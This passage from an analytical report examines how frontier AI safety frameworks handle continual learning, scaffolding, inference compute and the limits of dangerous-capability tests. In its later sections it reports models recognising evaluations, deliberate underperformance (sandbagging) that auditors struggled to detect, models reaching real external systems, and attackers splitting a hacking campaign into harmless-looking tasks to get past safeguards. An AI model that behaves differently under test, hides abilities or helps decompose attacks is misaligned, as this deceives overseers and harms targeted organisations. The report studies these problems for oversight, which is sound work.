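The assumption that testers have covered every possible memory is also unrealistic. They mostly use short conversations, which are very different from the notes a system builds up over six months of work. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting a system through long simulated histories, with ordinary users in some and attackers in others. Testers would pause the learning at intervals and measure what the system can do and what it tends to do. This method is practical for memory because the weights stay fixed, so testers can save a set of notes and repeat a test on it exactly.

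Even a large number of simulated histories might miss something. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that small differences in a system's experience could grow over time, as they do in weather, and that the system might settle into a bad pattern that none of the simulations reached. They don't know how common either problem is.

### When an assessment is 42 updates old

Suppose a thorough assessment takes six weeks and the system updates every day. The testers have to work on a saved copy, so their result is 42 updates out of date when they publish it. If they start again immediately, the first result remains the latest for another six weeks, and by then it is 84 updates out of date. If the system instead produced a new checkpoint every five hours, it would go through about 200 checkpoints in the first six weeks.

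The number of updates is a poor measure of how much the system has changed. Suppose the assessed copy refused 99 percent of dangerous requests. If each update lowers that figure by 0.1 percentage points, the system refuses 94.8 percent after 42 updates and complies with about five times as many dangerous requests as before. If each update instead moves the figure up or down by 0.1 points at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the typical net change is only about 0.65 points. Steady movement is the greater worry with live feedback, because the reward pushes the model in the same direction every day.

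The delay is harmless if the system is far from any threshold and learns only narrow things. A model like Tab could receive thousands of updates on when to stay silent without getting noticeably closer to helping with a biological weapon. But if the system was only just below a threshold, or if the case for its safety depends on it refusing harmful requests or being honest, the delay is a serious problem.

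The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", where a company reassesses a system once it has moved a certain distance from its assessed state. The company would have to set the bound well below the largest change it can tolerate, because the system keeps changing during the reassessment. If the company can tolerate a 5-point fall in the refusal rate and the rate falls 0.1 points a day, it will fall 4.2 points during a six-week assessment, so the assessment must begin after a fall of 0.8 points. That is close to the difference of about 0.6 points that chance alone typically produces between two measurements on a test with 500 requests.

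A simpler solution is to hold updates back until the tests are finished. Users would then always have a tested system, but it would be six weeks behind the newest one. This works when the company trains one model for everyone, but not for personal memories, which would be useless if they arrived six weeks late.

Google's framework could help in some ways, since Google plans to learn from monitoring its models after release and may update its safety cases as a result. But Google typically checks for new abilities after a round of post-training ends. A system that is retrained frequently finishes several rounds a day, while one that learns continuously never finishes a round. The framework also doesn't mention memory.

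### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize future improvements to medical software when it approves the software. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a new device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though other significant changes still need one. Congress wrote this approach into law in December 2022.

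The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals. Each new version would have to find at least 92 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raise no more false alarms than before. A version that failed would not be released to hospitals. The plan would not cover using the program on children, however well it performed. FDA guidance also lets a plan cover updates that software makes automatically and updates that differ from one hospital to another.

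Parts of this would transfer well to frontier AI. Cursor already tests each checkpoint before release, so a plan would mainly add public limits and a fixed standard for comparison. A plan also has a better default than a list of events that trigger a new assessment, such as the one OpenAI keeps under its Frontier Governance Framework. A manufacturer has to go back to the regulator for any change its plan doesn't cover, whereas OpenAI can go ahead with a change that isn't on its list without a new assessment.

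Continued learning is harder to oversee in a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything, than in a medical device, which has a stated purpose and an outcome to measure. A company can't describe in advance what the model will learn from millions of users, and no single score would show that the result is still safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal to run standardized tests on medical devices as they learn, but consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system thoroughly after every step. Reusing the same test is also a problem, because a company that keeps only the updates that pass will gradually select for models that are good at that test.

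The United States also has no regulator to approve such a plan for a frontier model. California's SB 53 does not require developers to get permission for changes, but a developer could write a plan into its own framework, which would give the plan some legal force. The plan could, for example, allow daily updates to style and coding skill as long as refusals and honesty stayed within fixed limits on tests that the training team never sees. Any other change would need a full assessment first.

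## Scaffolding, tools and computing power at the time of use

People can get more out of a model without changing its weights by connecting it to a search engine, letting it try again after a failure, or paying for it to work on one problem all night. The model premise is that such choices matter less than the weights, so a company's tests in its own set-up show roughly the most that anyone else will get from the model.

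### How the same weights can do more

A language model often makes mistakes when it multiplies large numbers, but it can write a line of code that does the multiplication. A scaffold runs the code, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model to continue. A scaffold can also connect a model to a web browser, a command line or laboratory equipment.

Scaffolds also help with long tasks, where small error rates add up. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time finishes the whole task 35 percent of the time. If the scaffold checks each step and lets the model retry a failed step once, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole task about 90 percent. The retries add roughly 10 percent to the work. This assumes that software can recognize a failed step, which is much harder when an experimental plan has a subtle flaw than when a program crashes.

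A scaffold can also run several copies of a model. One copy may divide the work among the others, or a hundred copies may attempt the same problem while a separate program picks the best answer.

All of these methods use more inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model. Developers usually measure it in the tokens a model reads and writes. The simplest way to use more is to let the model reason longer before it answers, or take more actions before it has to stop.

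### Gains expressed as extra training

These techniques are hard to compare because researchers report their results on different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve a model as much as the technique does. Effective compute applies much the same idea to better training methods.

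One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The gain from the tools was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Most of the figures are minimums like this one, because the researchers could compare an improved model only with existing larger models.

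| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
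| An agent that delegates to copies of itself and keeps notes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. They cite an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, and 0.01 percent is $5,000, so far more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one.

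Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies to a particular kind of task. A calculator helps with arithmetic and not much else, while more training helps with almost everything, so a gain of 20 on a math test does not bring a model 20 times closer to helping with a weapon. Developers also now train their models to reason step by step and use tools, so a current model already includes much of the improvement from these older techniques.

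### What a larger token budget buys

The best recent measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models with far more tokens than testers usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, each attempt could use 5 million tokens instead of the usual 64,000. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the limit was 10 million instead of 1 million.

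The main experiment covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and five tests. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which summarized earlier work when the record became too long and let a model submit up to 999 answers to a problem. Models received feedback on whether each answer was right in half of the runs, and only confirmation that the answer had been saved in the other half. Results from two earlier sets of hacking tests brought the total to twelve models.

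Larger budgets substantially improved performance on hacking, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of command-line work. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder problems and did so more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore increasingly underestimate new models. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and regard the results as a lower bound.

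More tokens don't help on every test. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reported that on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra computation helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helped little where feedback was missing or slow. This suggests that a small token budget distorts hacking tests more than biology tests, because an attacker finds out almost at once whether an exploit works but may wait days to learn whether a culture has grown.

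Two other studies found weaker effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of the puzzles it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A much larger token budget brought almost no improvement, because the model used the extra tokens unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose unevenly with spending. On a defensive test, in which agents investigated a security incident, more money and more tool use made no meaningful difference.

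There is also good evidence that the model matters more than the token budget. AISI tested seven models, released over eighteen months, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and a shorter one on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the operator. But with the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed in the corporate attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly six times as many. McFadyen and colleagues note that a newer model, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, later became the first to complete both attacks.

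The model premise therefore describes fairly well which models are more dangerous than others. It is less reliable for deciding whether a particular model is below a threshold, because the answer can depend on how much the tester spent.

### A score at every budget

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report ability as a function of inference compute instead of as a single score. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate on hacking tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points, so a tester can plot a fairly simple curve.

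Suppose a model solves 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks with 1 million tokens per attempt and 42 percent with 10 million, and the company considers 60 percent dangerous. If the score keeps rising 12 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, the model would reach 60 percent at about 316 million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, an attacker could run an attempt of that length for about $630, a risk the company might miss if it looked only at the 42 percent score. The score might rise more slowly at larger budgets, so the company should test at 316 million tokens if it can.

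The price of tokens matters as much as the curve. If tokens became ten times cheaper, an attacker who could previously afford 10 million per attempt could afford 100 million, and the success rate would rise by 12 points with no change to the model's weights. The low-budget end of the curve is also useful to a company worried about many attackers with little money.

Testers sometimes have good reasons to keep the budget small. When AISI estimates how long a task models can complete, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate an estimate. It acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. A small, fixed budget works well for comparing models but poorly for finding out how dangerous the best one is.

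The number of tokens an agent needs also grows quickly with the length of the task. According to The Decoder, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. This pattern comes from 289 software and hacking tasks. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would therefore stop an agent before it finished many tasks that take an expert much more than an hour, including most serious cyberattacks.

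AISI warns that accurate testing is becoming expensive, but a frontier developer can probably afford it for now. One of the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues used has 71 puzzles, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At $2 per million tokens, the whole test would cost at most $35,500. With a limit of a billion tokens per attempt, the maximum would be $710,000, which is still small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

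### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level, and called for new tests after every fourfold rise. If a model tested just below the warning level, its effective compute could rise fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5.

The margin becomes too small if someone invents a better scaffold in the meantime. In the table below, the alarm is at 1 and the dangerous level is at 6. The last row uses the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, or about 1.7-fold in three months.

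| Situation | Level reached | Compared with the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Just under the alarm | 1 | One sixth |
| After fourfold growth | 4 | Two thirds |
| After fourfold growth, with a new scaffold worth 1.5-fold | 6 | Equal |
| After fourfold growth, with a new scaffold worth fivefold | 20 | 3.3 times as high |
| After three months' growth, with a new scaffold worth fivefold | 8.7 | 1.4 times as high |

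A fivefold gain from scaffolding would not be unusual compared with those reported by Davidson and colleagues, whose paper appeared three months after the policy. But the calculation treats a gain on one kind of task as a general improvement and assumes that gains from training and scaffolding multiply. Both assumptions probably exaggerate the danger in most cases.

Anthropic had partly anticipated this problem. It counted a model as dangerous if the model already had the relevant ability or could gain it through improvements costing less than 1 percent as much as its training. Those improvements explicitly included fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and better prompts. Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' review would have been cheap enough to count. Anthropic also planned to test for gains from such improvements every three months, even if effective compute had not risen fourfold.

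These rules covered every scaffold Anthropic knew about, but the definition was limited to the best techniques "we are aware of at the time". The fivefold gain in the table therefore has to come from a scaffold Anthropic did not know about. The quarterly tests would shorten the delay before Anthropic noticed a new scaffold, but the last row of the table shows that three months could be too long.

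Under the policy, Anthropic would also stop offering a model to new customers if it was already in use and turned out to be able to pass the tests for dangerous abilities, and would check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. That expectation would be reasonable for a model at 5 on the table's scale, but not for one at 20.

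In October 2024, Anthropic dropped both the sixfold figure and a rule about using 1 percent of compute for elicitation. It promised instead to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. That is reasonable, since no single number could suit both a calculator and a scaffold that runs for a week. But outsiders could use the old numbers to do the calculation above and see that the margin was thin, which is impossible with the informal forecasts that replaced them.

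### Which set-ups the companies test now

Google aims to test its models with appropriate scaffolding, inference compute and other additions, so that it also assesses the systems that people "will likely" build with them. It ties this testing to particular threats, which is sensible because hacking and poisoning require different tools.

However, if Google tested only with the scaffolds it considered "likely", a breakthrough could still surprise it, even if it had judged each one's chances correctly. Suppose that 30 groups are working on better scaffolds for hacking, and each has a 3 percent chance of a breakthrough before Google's next assessment. No particular breakthrough is likely, but the chance of at least one is about 60 percent.

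OpenAI includes tools in its thresholds. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity if a "tool-augmented model" can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The Critical level in biology similarly covers a model that can carry out the full process of making a biological threat when connected to equipment. OpenAI therefore cannot dismiss a dangerous result just because the model needed tools to achieve it.

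In designating Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model could find and exploit such flaws "with the right tools and access". OpenAI's published benchmark results are for Astra with the access that approved security professionals get, not with the default settings. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These assessments were much closer to testing a system than asking a model questions about hacking, but the threshold does not specify which tools count, how many tokens an attempt may use, or how many attempts are allowed.

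OpenAI also promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. That helps with scaffolds that appear after a release, although the framework sets no deadline for reassessment. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to look for evidence of risk, but the policy does not specify which scaffolds or how much computing power its testers should use. None of the three frameworks requires a company to publish scores for a range of computing power.

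### Scaffolds that other people build

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Software the hackers had written around the model divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually and gave Claude access to common hacking tools. People made only a few of the important decisions.

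The hackers used the model as Anthropic had released it, but in a system that Anthropic had not built. Anthropic's testers could perhaps have built something similar, since the tools were ordinary, but they would have had to think of the same design and put a similar amount of work into it. Anthropic was able to discover the campaign because the hackers were using a model on its servers, not a downloaded copy.

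The frameworks effectively make the model's developer responsible for foreseeing such systems. The developer knows the model best, and if it hosts the model, it can see how people use it. But the person who writes a scaffold knows more about what the finished system can do. That person may work at a small software company with no safety framework, and the law mostly doesn't cover this kind of work. California's SB 53 and the EU's rule on modified models both depend on how much computation someone uses for training, and writing a scaffold involves no training.

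Making every scaffold builder test for dangerous abilities would be excessive, because most scaffolds do things like sort email or fix bugs. It would be more practical for developers to retest their hosted models regularly with the best public scaffolds and ask their largest customers to report surprising gains in abilities such as hacking. Neither measure would reveal a scaffold that criminals kept secret.

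Monitoring is the main defense against those operations, and it has to follow each one across many separate requests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had made Astra's safeguards better at using context from several conversations, and that it monitors high-risk users more broadly. These measures address attacks divided into innocent-looking pieces, at least while the attacker keeps using the same account.

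### Thresholds that depend on a company's progress

Some thresholds describe the results of using a model rather than the model itself. Google's threshold for accelerating AI research applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", substantially speeding up progress compared with the past. A model that Google had trained but not yet used could not meet this definition, however capable it was. If two companies ran identical weights, progress might speed up only at the one with enough chips and well-organized researchers.

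OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement also depends on conditions at OpenAI. A model reaches it when its impact, relative to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That impact would change if OpenAI reorganized its teams or gave them more computing power to run the model.

One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Whether they can do so depends on the price of computation as well as the models' abilities. If the models could do all the work at eight times the cost of the staff, they would not meet this condition, but the same models would meet it if new chips halved the cost of running them.

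The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise predict, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic revised its definition in April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

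The definition is hard to apply mainly because it depends on what would have happened without AI. If effective compute normally rises ninefold in a year, twice that rate means 81-fold growth. Suppose the company reached 81-fold because computing power and algorithmic efficiency each rose ninefold. The extra computing power might come from buying more chips. The extra efficiency might come from AI tools, newly hired researchers or having more chips for experiments, and nobody can rerun the year without the AI tools to find out how much they contributed.

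AI could also be contributing a lot to progress even if the overall pace looked normal. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year because new ideas had become harder to find, but AI tools kept it at ninefold, the tools would have doubled the exponential rate of progress. Anthropic decided in July that this would not meet the threshold. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, and that the trend might continue without accelerating if other factors kept slowing progress by a similar amount. That choice is defensible, but a model with the same effect on research would meet the threshold in a year when new ideas were easier to find.

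Measuring progress directly has some advantages over testing a model on sample research tasks. It captures the combined effect of the weights, scaffolds, budget and people, and a company has a strong incentive to get as much research out of its models as it can. But a company may need months of data to recognize an acceleration that is already under way. Anthropic allows for this delay by counting expected as well as observed acceleration, and its November 2026 announcement relied on expected acceleration. An outside evaluator would find it much harder to check a forecast about Anthropic's own research than to repeat a test on the same weights.

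## Whether tests can show what a model is able to do

A company can repeat a test on the same weights and get roughly the same result, but still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The measurement premise is that tests find a dangerous ability before it matters. Companies have mostly relied on this premise to conclude that a model that did nothing dangerous in testing is unable to do anything dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI said that in the areas its framework tracks, "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that the models were safe to deploy.

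### From failed attempts to inability

One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows that it can't only if several conditions hold. The testers have to draw out the model's full ability, which is difficult when a new scaffold or a larger token budget can raise its score. The test task has to represent the real harm, and the model has to perform as well as it can. The test also has to be hard enough to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Once nearly every new model passes, the test is saturated and no longer separates them.

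Even if all of these conditions hold, a modest number of failed attempts leaves considerable doubt about whether a model can do a task. The table covers a model that fails every attempt. The second column gives the highest success rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence, and the third applies that rate to someone who can try 100 times.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
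|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Testers often give a model only a few attempts at each task, so for any one task they are usually near the top of the table. This matters most for hacking, where an attacker may be able to retry with little effort. A 1 percent success rate is less useful to someone who has to spend weeks in a laboratory on each attempt.

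OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning that most alarms are correct and that the tests catch most models over a threshold. To measure either, it would need a collection of models known to be dangerous, just as a hospital needs biopsy results to check a new cancer test. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out, so even its positive cases are uncertain.

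### Dangers that have no good test

OpenAI sets full thresholds only for risks it can measure. Its secondary list therefore includes several worrying abilities that nobody can yet test rigorously, along with some that cause harm only indirectly, by weakening other safeguards. The list includes carrying out a long attack without human direction, surviving and spreading without human help, and undermining the safeguards placed on the model. In all three cases the model itself may be the adversary, whereas the main thresholds were designed mostly with human attackers in mind.

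The secondary list does have consequences. For instance, if a model is High or Critical in one of the three main areas and is also found to have long-range autonomy, OpenAI must also write a report on safeguards against misalignment. But this requirement depends on the main tests. A model that hid its hacking ability would stay below High, and OpenAI would not have to write the report. OpenAI has a separate rule for models that underperform on purpose, but it helps only if someone suspects a model of doing so.

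There is still a reasonable case for requiring thresholds to be measurable. If nobody can measure a threshold, staff can't tell when to act, and the company can interpret it however it likes. But a company using such a framework will focus most on the dangers that are easiest to test for, which are not necessarily the largest.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Most tests of dangerous abilities use stand-ins for the harmful task, because nobody can responsibly have a model carry out the real harm. Ordinary office work is a useful comparison because researchers can check how well benchmark scores predict performance on actual office tasks.

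In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the standards Epoch expects of its employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still counted this as failure because a person would have had to find and fix the mistakes in every piece of work.

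Few benchmarks would catch some of these mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Companies increasingly use AI in their own research, including safety research, so an error like this could end up in a risk assessment.

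A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six newer models, and none met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two are roughly tied on the index Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

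The 17-point gap is a problem for any company that compares models by their benchmark scores. The company might skip a thorough assessment of a new model because its score matches that of a model already assessed, and so badly misjudge how well the new model does one kind of work. Epoch's sample of tasks is small and comes from one organization, so the size of the gap may not carry over to hacking or biology. But there is no obvious reason why benchmarks would predict ability better in those areas.

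Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for why models perform differently on benchmarks than at work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people. Companies also sometimes train their models for the benchmark. All of this would make models look more capable than they are, and when a company assesses a dangerous ability, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it.

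This mistake can't be relied on, though, because performance on real work can rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge that an AI agent has completed a real freelance project as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects to that standard when the index first appeared, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8 percent. The newer agents also had better scaffolding, so the better model explains only part of the sixfold increase.

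METR's time horizon, which many people use to follow AI progress, has similar problems. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. One of its main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, thought that many people overstate its precision, and stressed that it does not measure how long an AI can work independently. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in the collection behind the measure, about 34 percent, have public solutions that models have probably seen in training. It is unclear how many of those are among the 97 tasks that METR used.

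### Saturated tests and the ASL-3 decision

Biology is the clearest case of tests that stopped showing how risky a model is. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

If a model can't answer basic questions about laboratory work, it probably can't guide a novice through it, so a low score on a quick test is reassuring. A high score is much less informative, because a model may answer correctly and still be a poor guide for someone with no practical experience. The quick tests therefore became much less useful once models began to pass them.

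A more direct method is to compare novices who do harmless laboratory tasks with AI to novices who do them without it. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

Trials like this also need many participants. Suppose that 10 percent of novices succeed without help and 20 percent succeed with a model, so the model doubles their chances. With 50 people in each group, a standard analysis would miss the difference about 70 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group, so they would have to recruit, equip and supervise about 400 novices to test one model.

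Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They include programs that block dangerous questions and answers, rewards for people who report ways around the blocks, and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was over the company's threshold for helping with chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that it was.

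Anthropic prepared the way for this decision in October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to add the safeguards if the evidence is ambiguous.

Anthropic said it made the change because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or raise an alarm well below the dangerous level, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. The same update revised a threshold that was too cautious. Anthropic had planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself independently, but decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It kept the ability as a checkpoint that leads to more testing.

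This was probably the right decision, since a company that relied on its 2023 biology tests would have learned almost nothing from them by 2026. However, a company that names its tests and passing scores in advance cannot quietly choose easier ones after seeing the results, and this advantage of fixed tests is hard to replace.

### What replaces a saturated test

Anthropic's tests for automated AI research have followed a similar course. A security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the best task-based tests had saturated and that Anthropic kept its "low" risk rating with noticeably less confidence. More generally, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

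A company in this position can ask its own staff how useful the models are. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic used such a survey to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people are poorly calibrated when they answer similar questions.

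METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic seems to have reached a correct conclusion on evidence that did not support it, and that evidence might have looked much the same if the conclusion had been wrong.

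By autumn the answer was less clear. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data for this review. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain.

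Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors move faster. Other outsiders reading this assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgment about material they can't see, whereas anyone can in principle repeat a public test on a public model.

### Models that recognize tests

So far the tests have had ordinary limitations, such as small samples and poor proxies. There is a different problem if a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave differently than it would in real use.

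Models have been fairly good at telling tests from real use since at least 2025. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models estimate which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. People scored 0.92. People and models did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

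These models had instructions to look for tests, but some models also do it without prompting. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated auditor. That figure is a minimum, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved more often in some experiments, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test.

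A test of ability can still be valid if the model recognizes that it is being tested. A student who knows she is taking an exam still can't answer a question about something she never learned. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of behavior, which are meant to show what the model would do if nobody were watching.

In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough to detect a badly misaligned model, partly because the model may have recognized the tests. This was close to METR's main disagreement with the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its argument the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

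More realistic tests would help, but a model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems after testers mistakenly told them they were in a simulation without internet access.

### Deliberate underperformance

If a model recognizes a test of dangerous abilities, it could fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. This would make failure a less reliable sign that the model lacks the ability, because a model that hides an ability well looks the same as one that doesn't have it.

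*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, studied how well auditors can distinguish a model that hides an ability from one that lacks it. One team prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify those models from either their answers or their internal activity. Further training on correct examples restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, so an improvement did not prove that a model had hidden an ability.

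That last result is still useful for a safety framework. A company does not need to know whether a model was sandbagging if it knows the most that the model can do, and training brought that out in either case. However, the method requires examples of correct answers, which are hard to supply for something that no person has done. People had also trained the sandbagging models to underperform, and a model that learned to do this by itself might be easier or harder to correct.

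Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it, or by using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored if it had tried. OpenAI does not explain how to calculate the bound, but testers could estimate it from related abilities. Suppose that earlier models all scored 3 to 7 points lower on a test of dangerous biology than on a test of general biology. If a new model scores 70 on general biology and only 40 on dangerous biology, OpenAI could assume that its real score on dangerous biology is as high as 67.

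This rule is sensible for a model that fails suspiciously on one subject, but it would miss a model that underperformed on both tests, because the pattern of results would look normal. If testers also allowed for that possibility, the upper bound would rise so far that almost every model would count as dangerous.

### From inability to propensity

As arguments from inability get weaker, companies need other reasons to believe their models are safe. They can argue that safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. The second argument is about propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do.

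Both of the older frameworks now allow such claims. OpenAI lists five claims it could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and only one is that the model can't act autonomously. Two are about propensity, namely that the model applies human values in new situations and that it reliably follows instructions. The other two are that people and other AI systems would catch harmful actions, and that the model lacks the access it would need to cause severe harm.

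In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic expects a developer's argument about sabotage risk to rely heavily at first on the models' limited ability. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer should add monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside the company, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic practiced for this in October 2025 with a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report noted that the company's policy had so far applied mainly to serious misuse by people, and judged the risk from the models' own misaligned actions to be very low but not fully negligible.

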